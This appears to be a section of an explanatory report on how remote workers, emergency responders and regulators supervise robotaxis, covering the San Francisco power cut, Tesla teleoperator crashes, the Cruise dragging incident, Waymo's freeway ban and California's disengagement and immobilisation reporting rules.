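One possible safeguard is to have a second worker agree before a car that has stopped for a school bus or a red light moves again. That would take more of the workers' time, which Waymo had run short of in San Francisco three weeks before the Austin incident.

### When many cars ask at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, a precaution that dates from the company's early days in service. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came at once that a backlog built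 up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams.

*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. The backlog of requests to remote workers may not fully explain why the cars stopped. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car without a connection cannot get an answer however many workers are free.

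An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose 20 workers look after 400 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the workers can give 40 answers a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a question every 20 minutes, which makes 20 questions a minute and keeps the workers busy half the time. When the traffic signals go dark, each car sends a question after every 5 minutes of driving. At first, 80 questions arrive each minute and the workers answer 40.

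The queue does not grow for ever, because a waiting car sends no new questions. If *N* cars are standing still, only 400 − *N* are driving, and the queue stops growing when they send questions no faster than the workers can answer:

$$\frac{400 - N}{5} = 40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = 200$$

Half the fleet is then stopped in the street at any moment. Each car drives for 5 minutes, then waits 5 minutes for an answer that takes a worker 30 seconds. Cars ask four times as often as usual and wait about ten times as long for each answer. About 130 cars are already stopped after the first five minutes.

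Doubling the staff to 40 would eliminate the queue. Halving the questions to one for every 10 minutes of driving would nearly eliminate it, and is much easier to arrange at short notice. Waymo in effect chose this second option when it began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, but the cars then cross more intersections without a person checking. Zoox, another robotaxi company, said in its letter to Markey that it tracks how busy its remote workers are and offers fewer rides when they are overloaded.

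The example assumes that a car drives off as soon as it gets its answer. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in a post for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Someone may then have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the company handles every car as a separate case.

Human drivers also slow down when traffic lights are out, but they can each decide what to do without waiting for help. Robotaxis share a pool of remote workers that companies size for normal days, so cars can wait longer when many need help at once. The delay matters most when someone urgently needs the car to move. In 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance at a shooting in Austin, and Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) linked the incident to the limits of remote supervision.

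### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla wrote in its letter to Markey that its remote workers may take direct control of a car as a last resort. They may do so only once the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h), and may then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). This lets them move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to collect it. The other six companies wrote that their workers do not drive. However, Waymo has a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road, which lets a worker make the car creep forward at 2 mph at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

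Tesla's teleoperators have had several minor crashes. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin stopped and would not continue, so the safety monitor, a Tesla employee riding in the car, asked for help. A teleoperator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h), according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. The monitor had minor injuries, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

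In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. According to Tesla's filing in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a teleoperator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and scraped a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph (14 km/h). In May 2026, an empty robotaxi stopped on a dead-end street in Houston. According to Tesla's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), a remote worker was getting the car out when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

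These accounts come from the crash reports that companies must file under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Each report has a written narrative and coded fields, and in Tesla's reports the two do not always match. According to the narrative in the barricade report, a teleoperator was driving, but the field for the type of driver or operator reads "None" and the automated system is listed as "verified engaged". Anyone who sorted the data by those fields would have blamed the software for a crash that a person caused. Outsiders could not notice this until May 2026 because Tesla had the narratives redacted. According to Electrek, the Houston report was the first in which Tesla coded the operator as remote.

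By November 2026 the count had risen to five, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* in the newsletter Motorhead (2026). The fence, barricade and stump crashes match individual NHTSA reports. The other two rest on this one analyst's reading of the data, and NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that reports may be incomplete or unverified. The count is still plausible, because Motorhead found that two of the five reports had no remote operator in the coded field. That fits the fence and barricade crashes, which both happened before Tesla began coding remote operators.

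It is less clear what the five crashes show about remote driving. Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is to be expected because crash reports cover only collisions. Motorhead notes that more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describe no remote driver at the time of the crash, but those companies' remote workers do not drive. The reports also do little to rule out bad advice from remote workers, since Waymo left the remote worker out of its report on the moped crash.

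In at least four of the five crashes, the robotaxi was already stuck when the teleoperator took over. The alternative was to leave it there until someone arrived, which can also be dangerous on a busy street. Tesla has not said how many rescues teleoperators attempted, so the failure rate is unknown.

Signal delay makes remote driving harder than driving from the seat. The video has to reach the worker and the command has to travel back, so the time condition gains two terms:

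$$t_{video} + t_{notice} + t_{decide} + t_{act} + t_{command} + \frac{v}{2a} < \frac{d}{v}$$

Tesla gave Markey no figures for its delays. Motional's were 300 milliseconds from car to worker and 80 milliseconds from worker to car, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Motional's workers do not drive, but if a teleoperator with those delays were controlling the invented car that stopped 5 metres short of a van, the car would travel 5.3 metres in the combined 0.38 seconds at 50 km/h, using up practically the whole margin. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it would travel only 1.7 metres. The speed limit therefore greatly reduces the effect of delay, but Tesla's teleoperators still hit a fence and a barricade, so delay is probably not the whole problem.

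### Learning to drive through a screen

Vay, a Berlin company that uses remotely driven cars for a car-sharing service in Las Vegas, provides better evidence on remote driving. While a car is under remote control, a trained worker, not an automated system, drives it from a desk with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. The mistakes are therefore those of people driving remotely, without the added complication of a stuck robotaxi.

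Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 14,292 km of training drives by 25 remote drivers between August 2023 and December 2024. The drives took place in daylight without rain, on routes with speed limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h). The remote drivers announced what they were about to do to a safety driver in the car, who took over if the car did something else, broke a traffic rule or got into a potentially unsafe situation. A person supervising a learned policy has no such statement of intent to compare with the car's behaviour.

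Hans and Adamy attributed 183 of these overrides to the remote driver, or one every 78 km. In 69 of them, the remote driver had not responded in time to other traffic or to an obstacle. In 41, the car was leaving its lane, about four times out of five to the left. In 35, the remote driver had braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light. Another 14 involved a light that was changing to red. Hans and Adamy excluded technical failures and other people's mistakes from this count, so safety drivers probably had to step in more often than once every 78 km.

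Drivers with less than 200 km of remote experience accounted for 27 of the 35 cases of late braking. In 25 of those 27, they noticed the sign or light in time and called it out, but didn't brake hard enough. A person in the car feels it slow down, whereas Vay's drivers have to judge this mainly from their screens, which show the braking force as a number. Hans and Adamy surveyed 19 remote drivers for *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), and 11 described braking as a challenge.

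Drivers improved a great deal with practice, mostly within the first 400 km. Beginners saw a sign but stopped too late about once every 165 km, while drivers with 200 to 800 km of experience did so about once every 1,270 km. The interval between lane departures in slow turns rose from 197 km to 5,080 km, although the latter figure is based on only two events.

Tesla's teleoperators can hardly get that much practice from rescues. If a typical rescue covers 100 metres (a guess), a worker would need 4,000 of them to drive 400 km. Tesla wrote to Markey that its workers train in the classroom and behind the wheel and rehearse realistic cases in simulation. This training may make up for some of the missing practice, but workers still get less practice on real streets when Tesla needs remote driving less often.

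A low speed limit may not prevent many errors either. Of the overrides for a poor response to other traffic, 61 percent happened below 6 mph, often at intersections. Of those for leaving the lane, 44 percent happened below that speed. People therefore make many steering and timing errors within Tesla's limit, though at such speeds these will mostly cause cosmetic damage. The figures don't show that slow driving is riskier per kilometre, because the Vay cars drove slowly much of the time, averaging 13 mph.

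Most of the errors at Vay were also mild. Hans and Adamy put 104 overrides in a class that covers minor violations and situations where other road users would have had to react, but without an emergency manoeuvre. They saw a significant chance of damage to the car in only two cases. They acknowledge they cannot tell what would have happened without the override, which is the usual problem with counting interventions. Hans works for Vay, and the grading relied on judgement.

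### Advice, control and the missing count

The companies' main defence is that remote workers advise while the car drives. Under SAE International's definitions, this is correct for all of them except Tesla in its last-resort mode, because remote workers do not otherwise steer or brake. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, grants that Waymo's workers are not full teleoperators but calls them remote human drivers "in a very real sense". He argues that if they are drivers, their qualifications matter.

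The Austin case supports Koopman on the substance, whatever the remote worker is called, because a one-word answer from a worker in Michigan determined whether a car passed a school bus. The case gives less support to Markey's worry about overseas staff, since the wrong answer came from an American office and hiring only in the United States would not have prevented it. Markey's report objects that half of Waymo's remote workers hold a foreign driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and keeps the most complex tasks in the United States.

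Waymo and Markey's staff also disagree about delay. Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than network quality, noting that its two US sites are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's staff correctly reply that the overseas delay is two-thirds longer, but an extra tenth of a second each way is not important for a stationary car waiting several seconds for an answer. Markey's staff have a better argument about lost connections. The companies say that a car without a connection pulls over by itself, but this assumes that it can find somewhere to do so without help, and in San Francisco several cars did not get out of the traffic lane.

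The largest gap in the evidence is how often remote workers step in. Markey asked all seven companies, and all declined to say. May Mobility wrote that companies measure this differently, so the figures could mislead. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative because the car resolves most of them itself. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it does not apply to the share of sessions that changed the car's driving plan, which Markey also asked for and Waymo also withheld. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. Without the totals, these percentages do not show whether its cars need less help overall.

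Markey also asked about crashes and near misses that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had had none. Waymo declined to give details. Its letter was dated five weeks after one of its workers had sent a car past the school bus. The public learned of the worker's answer from the NTSB two weeks after the letter. NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not have revealed it, because there was no crash.

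Waymo's staffing figures give only a very loose upper limit on the number of answers its remote workers provide. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they could give at most 1.4 million answers a week, or about one for every 3 miles the fleet drives. The real number could be a small fraction of that. With the number of answers this uncertain, two known wrong answers, two years apart, are not enough to calculate an error rate, and there may well be others that nobody outside Waymo has heard of.

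Waymo could probably calculate its remote workers' error rate. It told Markey that it logs every interaction, scores workers on correctness and immediately withdraws a worker's certification after a mistake. In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme for Waymo, reviewing the training and visiting one of the offices, but Waymo gave Markey no error rate from the audit. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey had urged federal safety officials to investigate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has also announced a bill that would set standards for delay and qualifications and require companies to report on their remote operations.

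## Police and firefighters facing driverless cars

Police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews sometimes have to stop or move a driverless car, although they do not work for its operator and never agreed to supervise it. They would wave to a human driver or knock on the window. If the car is empty, they can signal and hope that the software responds correctly, contact the company, get in and drive, or block the car with their own vehicle.

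Designers of driverless cars generally assume that a car in difficulty can make itself safe by stopping, which is the idea behind the minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name. The car may have stopped where an ambulance needs to pass, and it may start moving again before anyone has checked around it.

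### San Francisco: a car that did not stay stopped

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal stopped partway because of oncoming traffic. A human-driven Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi and drove off. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. It ran over the woman, stopped with her underneath, and then started moving again to pull over. Koopman reconstructed the timeline from two investigation reports released by Cruise.

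| Time after impact | Car | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hits the woman at 30 km/h; software registers a side impact | |
| 1.78 s | Stops | |
| 1.83 s | Starts to pull over, dragging her | |
| Within 5 s | Still moving | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 s | Detects wheel slip and begins to slow | |
| 8.8 s | Comes to rest, about 6 metres further on | |
| 2 min | | A bystander's call alerts emergency dispatchers |
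| 8 min | | Emergency crews ask remote staff to keep the car still |

The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then moved off to clear the traffic lane because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, however. The car might have continued for 30 metres, but it stopped sooner because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

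Remote staff had almost no chance to prevent the dragging. If a worker connected at 5 seconds and took the usual 1.5 seconds to react, the stop command would have left Arizona at 6.5 seconds. By then the car was already slowing by itself.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. A 15-second wait, for instance, would have given a worker at least 10 seconds to look at the video, though it would also have blocked a lane. In August 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis had stopped together in the city's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. Koopman suggests that criticism of such blockages may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

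Waiting would have helped only if the remote worker then made the right decision, and the evidence on that is mixed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise, which filed the firm's report with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The firm never managed to speak to one remote worker, so the report quotes a Cruise employee's interview notes, which say the worker saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps. But Cruise's response team at first classed the crash as minor, apparently because the remote staff had described it as a "minor collision".

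The emergency crews used the communication link in the car to ask the remote staff to hold it in place while the crews freed the woman, and the car stayed where it was. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services.

### Austin: a car that would not move

Early on 1 March 2026, a mass shooting in Austin left three people dead and 14 in hospital, according to Tandon and colleagues. A Waymo picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road with an ambulance behind it.

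Axios described the episode from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds in and used his phone to scan a QR code on the side of the car to contact Waymo, which is the procedure in the company's guide for emergency responders. About 30 seconds later he was in the front seat. With Waymo's staff on the line, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

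The officer therefore needed about a minute and a half to clear the road. That was too long for the ambulance, which took another route, though the police said the delay had no serious consequences. Dealing with the car also kept the officer busy near the scene of a mass shooting. A human driver would probably have moved when the siren sounded or when a woman on the video shouted at the car to go.

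Some of the delay is hard to avoid. A man in the video suggests getting into the car. If any passer-by could get in and drive it away, the road might have been clear before the officer arrived, but robotaxis would also be easy to steal.

### California: cars that drove into closed lanes

On freeways, the more dangerous failure was that Waymo's cars kept going. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents in April and May 2026 involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In several, cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May, filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways later in the year.

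On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A road crew intervenes by closing the lane in advance, and has no other way to tell an approaching driverless car to keep out.

The following day, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared. In a traffic break like this, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, patrol cars with flashing lights zigzag slowly across all the lanes, and drivers are supposed to work out that they should stay behind. A Waymo reached the line of waiting cars, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. One patrol car swerved into the opening, and the Waymo eventually moved back into its lane.

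Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that the officers had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. They could only use their own cars to stop the robotaxi. An officer blocked the gap with one swerve, which took far less time than the call in Austin and probably worked because the software avoids obstacles of any kind. It is unclear whether the software recognised a police instruction. With this method, an officer must also drive into the path of a moving car, and there must be enough patrol cars to cover the gaps. Hogan has seen a single officer hold back six lanes of traffic, which would be much harder if one of the cars kept steering towards gaps.

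### The regulator intervenes on a whole fleet

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from running them on any freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety and cited their repeated entry into construction zones where people were working. The traffic break also contributed to the decision, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

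The order covered only California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued, but on freeways Waymo in effect went back to safety drivers. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that freeway tests continued with trained specialists behind the wheel.

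On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls. One, like the June recall, concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned intersections where an officer or city worker directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, and that some of them had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car in San Francisco had also stopped and then moved too soon in 2023.

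A regulator cannot stop a car that is heading for a road crew. The DMV took six days to respond to the Route 101 incident, far too late to meet the time condition for any single car. But an order to the company applies to every car at once. This matters because the cars share the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next may well do the same. That is probably why three cars entered the same closure. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV called them recurring. The DMV's description is more convincing, since the episodes happened again after a recall meant to prevent them.

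The absence of injuries says little either way. Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Suppose that each entry into a closure carries the same independent probability *p* of a collision. Three entries without one then rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, only values of *p* for which

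$$(1-p)^3 < 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.63$$

Three near misses are therefore consistent with a collision risk anywhere from negligible to more than 50%. But the order moves trips onto city streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions, so its net effect on injuries is uncertain.

The order will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problems. The June fix failed, which suggests that requiring only another update would not be enough.

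The DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. It accused Cruise of not disclosing that the car had dragged the woman, and said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video at its first meetings with officials. However, a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the video in three of those meetings, and Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging aloud. Officials could easily have missed the dragging, the one fact that distinguished a serious design failure from a collision that looked unavoidable. Waymo had much less control over what the DMV knew about the traffic break, because a passenger's video of it had spread widely online.

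### California's rules of April 2026

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced updated rules for driverless cars on 28 April. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others were to follow over the next months. The rules give emergency workers two new powers.

First, companies must provide a two-way link to their cars and answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. They must also give these workers access to a manual override, and each year they must update their plans for dealing with emergency workers.

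The second lets local emergency officials declare a zone that driverless cars may not enter. A company must direct any cars already inside to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. If its cars violate the restriction, the DMV can limit or suspend its permit.

California also set licensing and training standards for remote staff, covering both those who drive and those who only advise. This partly sidesteps the dispute over whether remote assistants count as drivers. Police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation, and the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, locations, speed or operating weather without taking it off the road altogether. The freeway order in November was a restriction of this kind. (The rules also changed what companies must report about their testing.)

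An answer within 30 seconds would have been far too late for the woman in San Francisco, who had been under the car for less than nine seconds when it came to rest. It would have made little difference in Austin either, even if the rules applied in Texas. The officer there got into the car about 30 seconds after he arrived, but took longer to switch off the system and drive away. A limit on the time from first contact until the car can be moved would address that delay. Companies may also struggle to answer within 30 seconds when many cars need help at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut.

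Emergency zones could keep more driverless cars from arriving at a shooting or a fire, but only if an official has time to declare one. They also cannot remove a car that is already stuck. During a traffic break, the zone would have to move along the freeway with the patrol cars. An officer who sees a car edging towards a gap has no time to send a message, so the car's software has to interpret the officer's signals itself.

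### How common the problem is

Tandon and colleagues argue that the minimal risk condition protects the car from collisions but takes too little account of the people around it. In one case from their survey, several driverless cars pulled over as designed during a storm in Austin but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and police officers had to move them. In San Francisco in 2022, officers pulled over a driverless car that had no headlights on. It stopped, moved forward after an officer walked away, then stopped again.

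Making the cars less ready to stop would not solve this, because they also sometimes fail to stop, or to stay stopped, when they should. The same survey lists cars that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and one that drove away from police officers. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is and what people nearby are trying to do, which the car often cannot tell.

Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand people better. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. They also mention an independent review that found some commercial robotaxis could already respond to traffic police. Waymo's November recall suggests that this ability is not yet dependable. Hogan points out that the person waving a car through a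 red light may not be a police officer. Requiring proof of authority would make cars harder to misdirect, but they might then ignore a real officer.

Closed lanes may be easier to handle, because road agencies usually know about them beforehand. A US government programme, the Work Zone Data Exchange, publishes closures in a form that cars can read. It covers only places where the local agencies take part, and a car still needs to recognise a closure that nobody has entered.

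Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample, drawn from public reports, is small and incomplete, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. Five of the eleven entries in their table come from a single legislative hearing in 2024. They also write that the Cruise car's sudden stop caused more harm, but Koopman's timeline shows that the additional harm came from the car moving again.

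The city of Austin had received reports of 172 incidents involving Waymo cars since July 2024 and classed about a third as safety issues, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo*. The count includes only what residents and city departments reported, and there is no trip total from which to calculate an incident rate.

Waymo's crash record looks much better. The company says that its driverless cars have 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer serious ones. These figures don't include the blocked ambulance, the traffic break or the Route 101 closure, because none of them involved a crash. They also wouldn't include the death of a patient whose ambulance arrived late. Human drivers also block ambulances and stray into closed lanes, but without a count of how often they do so, we cannot say whether Waymo's cars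 are worse.

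## Recorded takeovers in road testing and everyday driving

For more than a decade, California required companies that test automated cars to report how often someone had to switch the system off. Most of these takeovers ended without a crash, so the reports include interventions that crash files leave out, but they are hard to interpret as a count of successful interventions. The state dropped the requirement in 2026.

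### California's disengagement reports

Cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). About 4.2 million of those miles were driverless (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The year before, they drove 4.5 million miles, of which about 550,000 were driverless (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025).

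Every company with a testing permit had to file an annual report, whether or not its cars carried a safety driver. The reports left out private roads, other states, simulation and any system below Level 3. They also left out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a paid robotaxi service, so they missed most of Waymo's driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, by the California State Assembly's count, while all companies' test miles over roughly the same period came to about 23 million. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reported that Tesla recorded no test miles for the sixth year running. Its customers' supervised driving is Level 2, so none of their takeovers counted.

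The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the automated mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For a driverless car, the second condition was that safety required someone to deactivate the system. The company had to describe the cause in plain language and state whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started the disengagement.

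It is often unclear whether a takeover was "required", because the car might have coped by itself, so the company has to decide afterwards whether it was necessary. The regulator, California DMV, was also inconsistent about this. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the text of the old rule is narrower.

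### Why miles per disengagement does not rank safety

People ranked companies by these reports anyway. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a campaign group's press release, gives these figures for the latest period:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
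| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three mileages total 4.7 million, so they probably cover only testing with safety drivers. Consumer Watchdog concluded that Nuro was not ready to supply Uber's robotaxis. By the same reasoning, Zoox's cars would be three times as good as Waymo's. That gap is too large to be chance, because the 95 percent range for Zoox, based on 20 events, is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per event. But it could come from differences in the roads or in what each company told its drivers. The California DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

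Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, show how far wrong a ranking can go. They test identical software for the same distance.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Quiet suburbs | City centre |
| Instruction to drivers | Take over only if a collision looks imminent | Take over at the first doubt |
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous errors by the software | 20 | 100 |
| Errors the driver catches | 16 | 99 |
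| Precautionary takeovers | 0 | 400 |
| Miles per disengagement | 6,250 | 200 |
| Errors nobody catches | 4 | 1 |

Alder's software is no better than Birch's, although Alder looks 31 times better. Alder's cars made four dangerous errors that nobody corrected, while Birch's made one. If Birch had given its drivers Alder's instruction, they would have caught about 80 errors, and Birch would have reported one disengagement every 1,250 miles. The roads therefore account for a factor of five in the difference, and the instruction for another factor of six. Birch could also read the legal definition strictly, leave out the 400 precautionary takeovers and report one disengagement every 1,010 miles without changing its driving.

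In general,

$$\text{disengagements per mile} = e\,c + p$$

where *e* is the number of dangerous errors per mile, *c* the share that drivers catch and *p* the number of precautionary takeovers per mile. The rate falls when the software improves, but it also falls when drivers miss more errors.

Comparing one company's figures from year to year is safer, provided its routes and instructions to drivers stay the same. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Worse software could explain the drop, as could harder streets or more cautious drivers in the run-up to a robotaxi launch. The figures alone don't show which of these caused the drop, but they are a good reason to ask Nuro.

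### What California counts instead

California's rules of April 2026 abolished disengagement reports. The state's DMV wrote that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and it accepted an argument from people it had consulted, who wanted to avoid reporting routine deactivations. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies testing with safety drivers now report takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must report these even when a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened without the takeover.

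This improves the count by removing Birch's 400 precautionary takeovers, but a company must still make a judgement call, now about what counts as a malfunction. A broken sensor clearly qualifies. In Tempe, though, the sensors worked and the software followed its rules. A company could argue that software that misjudges a person's path while working as designed has not malfunctioned, and these misjudgements are the errors that most concern anyone supervising a learned policy. However, the definition includes "degraded" performance, so the DMV could insist on a broad reading.

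Companies also have to report hard braking during tests. An event counts if the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more. The report gives the gap and closing speed that triggered the braking, so readers can calculate the time-to-collision. It also gives the kind of object the system detected, with "no recognized object" as an option, so phantom braking should now appear in the reports. The count excludes events in which a safety driver takes over before the system brakes.

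For driverless cars, the new measure is the immobilisation, a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, on the spot or remotely. Companies report how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV previously learned of such stops from social media and the news. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes. It is unclear how many of those stops would count under the new rule, since a car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then drives itself away did not need a person to drive it.

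The rules on immobilisations and mileage also cover commercial robotaxi service, which the old reports did not. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires monthly reporting for test permits from 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports on deployed cars by 30 September.

### Sixteen thousand takeovers by ordinary drivers

None of this covers owners of cars with Level 2 systems, the largest group of people who supervise automated driving. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 of these drivers in 99 car models. The dataset, ADAS-TO, comes from cars running openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners install themselves. Openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips, and in the rest it only recorded while the car's factory system drove. Each 20-second clip is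 centred on the moment the system switched off and combines road video with the car's speed, pedal and steering signals, and distance to the car ahead.

Most takeovers had nothing to do with a hazard. In 60 percent of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping for a light or sign, so a raw count of disengagements in ordinary driving mostly measures routine manoeuvres. Wang and Zhou set these clips aside, along with unclear ones, and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another car. The sorting was imperfect, since team members who relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels agreed with them 79 percent of the time.

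In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. This does little to show foresight, because the median gap was 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake is commonly what switches the system off. The order still matters in crash records, because a disengagement just before an impact can look as if the system shut itself off and left the driver no time, when the driver's own late reaction may have caused it, as it did in Tempe.

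### Why danger can grow after a correct takeover

Taking over does not end the danger at once. In 2,031 of the cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, time-to-collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. When Wang and Zhou averaged the takeovers that involved braking, time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

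Suppose a car is 20 metres behind a slower one and closing at 5 metres per second, which gives a time-to-collision of 4 seconds. The driver takes over, but the closing speed stays the same for the next 1.2 seconds because the driver's foot is still moving or brake pressure is still building. By then the gap has shrunk to 14 metres and time-to-collision to 2.8 seconds, even though the driver did the right thing.

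Even braking that has already taken hold may not reverse the trend immediately. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the one ahead, time-to-collision (TTC) changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Without braking, the time to collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the braking deceleration *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. This threshold is 1.25 metres per second squared at the start of the example and 1.8 after the 1.2-second delay. Half as much braking, *c*²/(2*s*), is enough to avoid the collision if the driver keeps it up.

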